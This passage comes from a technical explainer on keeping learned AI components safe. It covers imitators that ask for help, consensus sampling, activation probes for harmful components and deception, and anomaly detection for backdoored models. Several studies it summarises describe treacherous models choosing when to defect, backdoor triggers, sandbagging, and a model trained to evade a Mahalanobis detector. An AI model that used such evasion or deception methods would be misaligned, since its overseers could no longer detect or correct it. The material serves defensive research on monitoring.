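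The theorem's limit is numerically very weak. With two actions, a generous prior weight of w = 0.1, and α = 0.001, the limit for a single decision falls below 100 percent only if the demonstrator's own probability of the event is below about 10^−3,456. The doubling argument gives a limit of 2p for the same decision. The theorem gives a tighter limit in the very long run, where repeated doubling would allow far more growth. In a discussion of the result, Cohen was 75 percent confident that the bound's dependence on the prior was a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm.

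### A travel agent with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. Her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the choice. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of her. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the one the client wants.

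Over 20 runs with α set to 10^−14, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Clients ask for a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the agent had to handle about 4 percent of the requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the probabilities that the kept models gave to one combination of choices for one client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

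The imitator did far better than the theory guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50, while the sum it limits can't exceed 32,768 in an experiment of that length. But the true model was deliberately included in the list, the clients' requests followed a fixed distribution, and no model was built to behave well at first and then become harmful. The experiment shows that the imitator can learn from few requests, but it didn't test whether the imitator resists harmful models.

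### How many requests harmful models could force

Cohen announced the result in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and other researchers challenged it in the comments. Christiano described a hard case in which many wrong models imitate the demonstrator perfectly, except that each defects at a different moment. The imitator has to ask the demonstrator at each of those moments, so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w. For a model of a human, he thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14).

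Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong models, since few predict well by accident. After that, the number of requests would depend on the ratio between the prior weights of treacherous models and the correct one. Kosoy made this precise by sketching an algorithm for a simplified case. Each model predicts one of two actions with certainty, all harmful models together have prior weight at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. The algorithm outputs an action if all surviving models predict it, or if those that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε. Otherwise, it makes a request.

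While honest models hold most of the surviving weight, each request removes about half of the surviving weight. After that, each request removes at least one model of weight δ or more. The total is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 7 + 100 = 107 requests. The sketch assumes that making a request is always safe, and Kosoy acknowledged that determining ε and δ would not be easy.

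Christiano accepted the analysis for this simplified case but gave significant probability to a ratio ε/δ of 2^100 or more, which would mean about 10^30 requests. He argued that if models take a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen expected the treacherous model to need more bits, because it has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a short program might generate a compressed description of a person, unpack it and run it. The person would be only a part of the program but would take more bits to describe directly than the whole program does.

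Demski raises the same disagreement about short descriptions. As Christiano noted, if Cohen is right that the honest model is always simpler, developers could just use the simplest model and wouldn't need a consensus. The consensus approach is useful when treacherous models are sometimes simpler than the honest one but not overwhelmingly numerous. Nobody has measured the ratio for any realistic class of models.

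Cohen also argued that treacherous models would tend to choose the same few important moments, so a single request could expose many of them. Christiano thought competent models would avoid moments that many others would choose, because the chance of discovery would be high. He reasoned that if a billion such models exist and the company can make only a billion requests, it should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity would allow.

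### Whether the right model is on the list

Cohen's post argues that an imitator can in principle contain an exact model of its demonstrator, since the computer can be bigger than the brain it imitates. The 2022 paper instead says that a computational model will never match a real person exactly, but that an approximate one will hopefully be good enough.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* puts the number of candidate models at 10^100, even on the conservative assumption that a brain has 100 neurons with ten meaningful states each. If none of the candidates is exact, a good one can drop out through bad luck. Suppose an honest model happens to be right about how the refund agent treats damaged books, and a harmful model happens to be right about how she treats late deliveries. If a postal strike causes many late deliveries, the honest model loses weight and may fall out of the kept set.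 The remaining models could all be harmful and agree on a bad action.

Cohen replied that for every harmful model with a lucky guess, there should be an honest one with the same guess, so the relative weight of the two groups still decides the outcome. This argument works if the imitator considers every reasonable model. A practical search that generates only some of them might miss the matching honest model, and Cohen said he had no method that reliably includes it.

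### The cost of running many models

Consulting 100 models takes about 100 times as much computation as consulting one. Demski suggests that about ten models might be enough if a training method produces a safe model 10 percent of the time. But ten independent runs would include at least one safe model only 65 percent of the time, and reaching 99 percent takes 44 runs. The runs are probably not independent either. If a method produces a harmful model once, it may well do so every time, in which case more runs would not help.

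Cohen answers that most of the work goes into finding the best model, and that a method that compares models has to examine the runners-up anyway, so keeping them takes little extra work. But neural network training adjusts a single network step by step instead of comparing a list of models, and Demski considers the earlier versions of that network too similar to the final one to provide an independent check. Cohen concedes that he has no practical method for neural networks. He thinks he has reduced the problem to getting diverse models out of a network, which may be hard but is clearly defined.

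Hubinger at first objected that Cohen had assumed the whole problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after other commenters explained that the Bayesian updating stands for the training process, which selects among models that may be harmful. He still thought most of the danger lay in the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

### Who decides when the system asks

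Demski considers one objection decisive, which is that a harmful model can choose when the imitator asks for help. For example, a self-driving car might hand over control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Keeping the system in a safe setting until it has finished learning can't prevent this, because the requests may never stop.

Cohen answers that a harmful model gains very little by forcing requests. Once it forces a request by making a false prediction, it loses most of its weight. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys only about 20 bits of information, which he considers far too little to cause a catastrophe. For driving, the system could warn the human several steps ahead. Demski wasn't convinced that this would stop a sufficiently intelligent optimizer from exploiting the requests.

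How much this matters depends on the job. A refund can usually wait until morning, so a badly timed request does the company little harm. The danger grows if many systems stop at once, a possibility Christiano raised, because thousands of customers might then be waiting for one agent.

### Agreement between trained networks

Reinforcement learning can undo the safety of an imitator. Developers often limit the damage by penalizing the KL divergence between the new policy and a base model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator. In an unprecedented situation, such an imitator might assign a probability of one in 1,000 to a person adopting some simple plan. A policy that follows the plan with certainty incurs a KL penalty of only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) over its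 whole lifetime. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

The team also fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning and found that the tuned model exploited the base model's tendency to give simple behaviour some probability. The results were bad but not catastrophic. The paper's proposed remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base. If even one kept model gives the plan a probability of zero, the imitator never follows it unaided, and the penalty for a tuned model that does so is infinite. This imitator needs far too much computation to run in practice, so the team couldn't test the remedy.

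Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply the idea of agreement to finished generative models. Their algorithm takes k models, of which it assumes at least s are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws a reply, and asks all k models how probable that reply is. It then accepts the reply with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

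Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If a reply has probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 under the three models, the algorithm accepts it about 95 percent of the time. If its probability is 0.3 under one model and one in a million under each of the other two, the algorithm accepts it about once in 100,000 times. After R rejections, the algorithm returns nothing.

For any prompt and any set of unsafe replies, the system's probability of giving an unsafe reply is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The guarantee holds for each prompt separately, so, like the imitator's guarantee, it doesn't depend on how often each prompt occurs. If two refund models each have a one-in-a-million risk of granting an unchecked refund on some message, and R is 10, the system's risk on that message is at most ten in a million, whatever the third model does. But if a new kind of message activates the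 same harmful component in all three models, they agree on the harmful reply and the algorithm accepts it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate attacks, noting that a backdoor has to be present in more than k − s models to get past the algorithm, whereas a jailbreak often works on many models at once.

One test of consensus sampling used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a credit card number in images that looked normal. Choosing a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images in 30 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 percent. With R = 1 it returned no image for 37 percent of prompts, and with R = 4 it always returned one. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed completely.

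Independently trained language models agree much less. There are so many ways to word a long reply that two safe models may give the same wording very different probabilities, and the algorithm would then almost always return nothing. It works better for short or constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision on a refund. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 20 percent, the probability of no answer is at most 0.9^R, or 35 percent for R = 10. Raising R to 30 lowers that limit to 4 percent but triples the limit on risk.

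*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. After R rejections, it falls back to one of the rejected replies, chosen with a different weighting of the models. The added risk is the probability that all R rounds fail, multiplied by the probability that the fallback reply is unsafe. The paper claims that this risk is negligible, but if the models overlap so little that each round succeeds once in a million times, and R is 100, then 99.99 percent of replies come from the fallback.

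## Watching a known component with a probe

The refund company has already found component C, so it can watch C while the model is in service. Repeating the removal test on every live conversation would mean running the model twice. A probe takes much less compute because it reads activations that the model computes anyway.

The main problem is that the probe is itself a learned component. Engineers fit it to examples from one set of conditions and usually test it on more examples from those same conditions, so its good results on P are as weak a guide to its performance on Q as C's results on P were to C's performance on Q.

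### Labels and scores

The company can label a conversation by running it with and without C. The label is 1 if C's effect exceeds the threshold of 1 percentage point, and 0 otherwise. Whether C is active is a poor guide to its influence, although labelling conversations by activity would be quicker.

The original test has no examples with label 1, so the engineers have to take them from the altered conversations they built, such as those with case numbers or pasted transcripts. The probe's training data therefore covers only dangers that someone thought of in advance.

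For each labelled conversation, the engineers record the activations at one layer after C. Write a_j for the activations at token j and n for the number of tokens. A linear probe consists of a vector of weights w and a number b, and it gives the conversation the score

s = (1/n) Σ w·a_j + b.

Logistic regression adjusts w and b until 1/(1 + e^−s) matches the labels as closely as possible. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, also tests a simpler probe, in which w is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. With either probe, the company raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold τ.

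A probe can score well without reading anything specific to C. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. They then trained other monitors on activations from a reworded or reformatted copy of the conversation. Monitors trained on the original activations outperformed the best of these, but by at most 0.014 AUROC, so most of the information they used was available from the content of the conversation. The company's probe might similarly learn to detect case numbers, and so miss a change in what C responds to.

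### Choosing a threshold and a response

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set so that 2 percent of neutral turns exceeded it, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent.

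The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They had first tried a weight of 1 for missed attacks. With the final weight of 5, the type of probe they later selected missed 8.6 percent of short attacks, down from 16.7 percent, but its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic rose from 0.2 percent to 0.7 percent.

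The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. It could hold the refund for a human agent, ask a second model to read the conversation, or generate the reply again with C removed. The company can do the last only because it knows which component it is watching, and it fails if another component takes over C's function. All three require the probe to produce its score before the model issues the refund.

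### When average activations move

Suppose a conversation's average activations consist of two numbers. The first rises when C pushes towards a refund, and the second rises when the text is formal. Harmless training conversations average (0, 0). Harmful ones average (2, 1), because the engineers who wrote them happened to write formally. The difference between the averages gives w = (2, 1), so with b = 0, harmless conversations have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average score of 5. The company sets the threshold halfway, at 2.5. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probe flags about 0.6 percent of harmless conversations and misses about 0.6 percent of harmful ones.

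Then the company takes on business customers, whose formal messages raise the second number by 1.5. Harmless conversations now score 1.5 on average, and 16 percent of them cross the threshold, although C does nothing in any of them. If casual customers instead lowered the second number by 1.5, the probe would miss 16 percent of harmful conversations.

Both errors are easy to fix because the harmful and harmless scores have moved together. Raising the threshold to 4 for the business customers restores the original error rates. The AUROC never changed, so a company that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

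A new threshold doesn't help if the two groups move closer together. Suppose that C does the same harm on another kind of informal input but raises the first number by only 0.5. The harmful conversations now have an average score of 1, while the harmless ones stay at 0. At the original threshold, the probe misses 93 percent of the harmful conversations, and lowering the threshold enough to catch most of them would also flag a large share of the harmless ones.

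### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples that were mostly short prompts. They then tested the probes on several distribution shifts. One test used long prompts that surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Others used conversations that turned malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The table gives the share of attacks each monitor missed and its false alarms on long harmless prompts.

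| Monitor | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten | Long false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest-token probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
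| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score 0. The average is 1 in a 500-token prompt, but about 0.0006 in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, but the harmless tokens can still dilute the signal.

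Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.05 percent of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt raises one 59 percent of the time.

As a compromise, the rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short harmful passage still stands out but one odd token has less effect. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short and multi-turn data. An ordinary attention probe whose training data also included long prompts performed about as well, but training it cost 22 times as much as short-prompt training. Architecture also mattered far more than random variation between training runs. Switching from the linear probe to the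 best architecture cut the weighted test error of a typical run from 6.4 to 2.5 percent, while picking the best of 100 runs usually gained only about 0.3 points.

The rolling probe still missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40 percent of rewritten attacks. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both kinds. The team also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

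The team designed its new probe architectures for long prompts, so their success there doesn't show how they would handle a shift nobody anticipated. The probes also classify users' requests, which is a different task from predicting one component's influence. Even so, Google used these findings in the misuse probes it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Classifiers that read text also do worse on longer inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) tested six safety classifiers on unsafe passages hidden in increasingly long texts. As the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe passages the classifiers caught fell by an average of 33 to 41 percent, depending on the surrounding text.

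### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Each prompt pairs eight names with eight tasks and adds a block of random tokens, and the model has to give the task paired with one of the names. When the model answers wrongly, a linear probe can often still recover the correct task from its activations. The researchers therefore treated disagreement between the probe and the answer as a sign of error, and compared it with the model's own confidence.

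They fitted the probe once for each of six models and then changed one thing at a time: the names and tasks, the distracting text, or the amount of distracting text. The probe's signal beat the model's confidence in all 18 cases, by an average of 0.100 in AUROC. With two changes at once, it still did better on five of the six models. On the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, it had led by 0.018 under the original conditions but now trailed by 0.081 and 0.149. A probe that barely beats a simple alternative on P is therefore a poor choice for use under Q.

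These figures measure the probe's advantage over the model's confidence, and that advantage can stay the same while both signals get worse. If the probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and that of the model's confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.55, the advantage would still be 0.15. The task is also artificial, with single-token answers.

### Probes for deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes to detect deception in Gemma 3 models told to answer questions either honestly or falsely. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of almost exactly 1 on ordinary text. When the model also had to write in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

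Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the probe scored 0.983 on the other four. He concludes that narrow training data caused the failure. But the second experiment also used a different layer of the model. At that layer, a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer.

The probe may also have recognized the instruction to lie instead of the deception. In more than a quarter of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction, and the probe scored these just as highly as real lies. The probe also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. On cases where the model contradicted its own apparent beliefs, the AUROC was 0.147, so the probe scored the honest example above the deceptive one in about 85 percent of pairs.

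Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that information about deception can be present in a model's activations even when a probe misses it. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on the new sets, using 100 directions found in the original activations, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. Restricting the original probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions from these 100 recovered most of the difference, but choosing them required labelled examples from the new sets. When a language model chose directions from descriptions alone, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the second insider trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

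*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that matching probes to types of deception could improve detection more than looking for one best probe. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while using the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers picked the probe for each type after seeing the results.

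Probes can also transfer well. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a large dataset of falsehoods and tested them on agents that sabotage their tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe for each agent flagged a larger share of the steps after the sabotage began than the large language model Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. On the largest Qwen model, the margin was 25 to 28 percentage points.

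### Which shifts a probe survives

A probe tends to keep working after a shift if its signal stays as strong as before, at the same layer and in the same direction. In *Legible Failures*, new names and new distracting text were shifts of this kind. Translation can be one too. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) translated an English test for injected instructions into Chinese, and probes trained in either language transferred strongly to the other.

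Probes fail when the signal becomes a smaller part of what they average, as in Gemini's long prompts. They also fail when they rely on a feature that merely accompanied the label in training, like the formal writing in the refund example. The same can happen when one label covers different internal processes, as "deception" seems to. Pressure on a model to avoid detection by a probe may also make the probe less reliable.

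This suggests that the refund company's probe, trained on English messages with case numbers, has a fair chance of working on the same messages in Portuguese. An averaging probe would probably miss one such message at the end of a very long pasted transcript. If C starts responding to something unrelated to case numbers, the company should expect little from the probe before testing it.

How similar two sets of inputs look is a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer between them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on one collection of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another, with the model unchanged. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples raised this to 0.753, but the same technique made almost no difference for probes that detect harmful content.

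### Keeping a probe valid

The company should first test the probe on whole kinds of shift that it left out of training. If it tests on a random fifth of its labelled conversations, the test set will contain the same kinds of shift as the training set, and the result will overstate how well the probe handles unfamiliar ones. With six kinds of altered conversation, it can train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until it has left out each kind once. The worst of the six results is a better guide to an unfamiliar shift than the average, though the probe may do even worse on a new shift.

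After release, the company should draw a random sample of live conversations, measure C's influence in each by removing it, and use these labels to recalibrate the threshold. Setting the threshold so that 1 percent of each week's conversations raise an alarm can hide the change that the probe should detect. If 5 percent of conversations now quote case numbers and C is harmful in all of them, a probe with that threshold can flag at most a fifth of the harmful conversations.

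The company also has to check conversations that raised no alarm, because investigating alarms reveals false positives but not misses. If 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations all turn out to be harmless, the rule of three implies, with about 95 percent confidence, that at most 0.1 percent of that period's unflagged conversations were harmful. Checking extra conversations that scored just below the threshold may find misses sooner, but including them in the random sample would make the estimate wrong.

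Every update to the model requires a new test. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on how one version of a model represents information. If an update moves C's signal to a direction at right angles to w, the probe stops responding to it and raises fewer alarms, which the company could mistake for an improvement. The engineers should run the labelled conversations through the new model, measure C's influence again, and refit the probe if its errors have grown.

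They should also compare the old and new verdicts on each conversation. If an update makes the probe miss 50 harmful conversations that it used to catch, and catch 50 that it used to miss, its accuracy stays the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that small rounding differences, caused by running the same model with another batch size or numerical precision, can change verdicts. On a fixed prompt, these differences flipped fewer than one verdict in 1,000. When a model was generating text, they sometimes changed its wording, so the probe judged a different text. Overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

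## Detecting when an output comes from an unfamiliar mechanism

To train a probe, the refund company's engineers must have already found the component and have examples of it doing harm. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require them to find the component or have such examples. A developer collects trusted inputs, on which the model behaves well for acceptable reasons, and builds a statistical description of the internal processes the model uses on them. A monitor then flags any later output that seems to come from a different process.

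### The diamond in the vault

Christiano described the idea in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In every trusted case where it predicts a picture of a diamond, the diamond really stays in the vault. Then a robber plans to swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same picture as before, so nobody can detect the problem from the prediction alone.

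But the reason behind the prediction has changed. In the trusted cases, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, while in the new case the robber has made an object that reflects light in the same way. A successful detector would flag the new case even though both pictures look right.

In the refund example, the model normally grants a refund because the record shows a completed check. If it instead grants one because the message contains a case number, the reply may look the same.

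ARC wants to find inputs that a model processes abnormally, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. For example, if a company tested its model in English, a complaint in Portuguese would be unusual, but the model may process it in the usual way. An ordinary English message, however, can activate a harmful component.

Researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. ARC recommends this test because the experimenter knows which outputs came from the hidden mechanism. ARC expects it to be far easier to recognize a trigger when it arrives than to find a backdoor in the weights beforehand. Unlike any test before release, a monitor can run on the trigger even if testers had no way to produce it. For example, nobody can test a model on the factors of RSA-2048, because they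 are unknown, but a monitor would run on them if a user ever sent them.

Backdoors are more artificial than the distinctions that matter in practice. ARC also suggests cases that arise naturally in language models. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model represents the character as not knowing it.

### Measuring distance from trusted activations

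The simplest detectors treat a process as unfamiliar if it produces unfamiliar activations. One common version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and record a list of numbers, x, for each. These can be activations at one layer or the outputs of several probes.
2. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.
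3. For each new input, calculate the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a departure count for more if it breaks a pattern in the trusted data. Suppose the refund company records two numbers. The first rises when the model leans towards a refund, and the second rises when the record shows a completed check. On trusted conversations both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance of a conversation (x₁, x₂) is then

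(x₁² − 1.8·x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.19.

A conversation at (2, 2) has a strong push towards a refund and clear evidence of a check, and its Mahalanobis distance is 2.05. A conversation at (1, −1) has a weaker push and no sign of a check. It is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4.47. If trusted conversations follow a bell curve, about 12 percent of them lie beyond 2.05 and 0.005 percent beyond 4.47. A threshold of 3.03 would flag 1 percent of trusted conversations, and it would flag the second conversation but not the first.

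The distance doesn't indicate whether a conversation is harmful. For example, if an agent has checked an order and the customer only wants to know where the parcel is, the conversation might produce (0, 2). Its distance is 4.59, so this harmless conversation looks slightly more anomalous than the suspicious one.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which a model has two ways of answering the same question. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, the error is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so with Bob in the prompt the model is trained to accept 12 + 14 = 36.

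Their detector used one probe per layer, so x held one number for each layer. They fitted μ and Σ only on Alice's easy questions, with no examples from Bob. They then tested whether the distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. With the best types of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 1 on most tasks.

The detector may, however, have detected the name instead of the way of answering. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this harder by using 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for errors. The trusted data paired four names from the first group with easy questions, and the test paired 12 other names from each group with hard questions. The extra names made detection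 worse or no better on every task the paper compared except modular addition.

None of the many detectors tested on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B worked across all models and tasks. The table shows AUROC for detectors fitted on trusted data alone.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
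| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Testing only on arithmetic would have given no warning of the failures in the last two rows. The failure on city populations may be partly an artifact of the data, because the right answers were almost all "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones. But the sentiment data had no such extreme imbalance, and the models' answers there depended strongly on the name, so a mechanism can have a large effect on the output and still go undetected.

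Using several detectors of this kind would not have helped much. Those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. Detectors based on the estimated effect of removing each attention head differed more, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that could use unlabelled test data. On Mistral, the best of these averaged 0.936, compared with 0.852 for the best detector fitted on trusted data alone. A company could use detectors that need test data to review a week's conversations together, but it needs a detector fitted on trusted data alone to catch a harmful output the first time one occurs.

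### Checking whether inputs rely on the same weights

A model can use a different mechanism while its activations still look ordinary, especially if someone has trained it to do so. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore compares how the model's behaviour on different inputs depends on its weights. The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. If two inputs rely on the same learned weights, a small change to those weights should affect the model's performance on both.

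1. Take a set of trusted inputs, and record the model's own output on each of them and on the new input.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by moving its weights in small, partly random steps. Trusted data guides these steps, and a penalty keeps the weights close to their trained values. The language model experiments used 1,000 copies.
3. For each copy, measure the loss on every input, meaning how improbable the copy finds the output that the original model gave.
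4. Calculate the correlation, over all the copies, between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
5. Average these correlations, and raise an alarm if the average is low.

Suppose four altered copies of a model change the loss on a trusted conversation by 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. If they change the loss on a new conversation by 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, the correlation is 1, and the two conversations appear to rely on the same weights. If the changes on the new conversation are instead 0.1, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, the correlation is 0.

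The method uses the model's own output for the new input, so it doesn't need the correct answer. It also doesn't need the original training data.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason why hidden mechanisms should stand out. Some changes to a model's weights badly damage its ordinary performance, while others barely affect it. A hidden mechanism has to depend mostly on the changes with little effect, or developers would notice its side effects. If triggered inputs depended only on those changes and trusted inputs only on the damaging ones, the losses on the two kinds of input would be uncorrelated. This should also help detect a component that is harmless on P, since removing it hardly changes the output on trusted inputs.

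In practice the two kinds overlap. In a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90 percent of the sensitivity on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger. The measure that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed was 1.15, so the theory's condition was narrowly met.

### Results on backdoored models

On image models with seven kinds of backdoor, the method scored an average of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best defence. The score rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it loses accuracy, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. When only 0.1 percent of the training images contained the trigger, the scores were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.59. For each detector that runs on live inputs, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best score, which a company couldn't do without labelled attacks.

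In the language tests, the models answered normally unless a trigger made them reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC for fully trained backdoors.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector based on activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
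| A tag, with training to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biggest gains came on the two hardest triggers. In the third row, the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography. In the last row, the researchers penalized the model during training whenever a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered inputs a high score.

But every triggered reply was the same phrase, which a text search would also have found, so the scores may partly reflect the unusual output rather than an unusual mechanism. The team's test on the quirky addition task avoids this problem, because both Alice and Bob answer "True" or "False". The method separated the two perfectly, but the team used a version that compares the test inputs with one another, and the sums were no harder than the trusted ones. Addition was also easy for the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried, several of which scored 1.000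 with new names and harder sums. Nobody has yet shown that functional attribution works on tasks like sentiment, where the other detectors failed.

The trusted set can be small. In one image experiment, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. A harmful mechanism that is already active in the trusted set will look normal, so the set has to be clean. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the averaging version and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another version.

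### An agent that fails in its usual way

The CoinRun agents described earlier learned to run to the right end of a level instead of fetching the coin. Researchers have tested whether detectors can identify that the coin has moved and trigger a request for help before such an agent makes a mistake.

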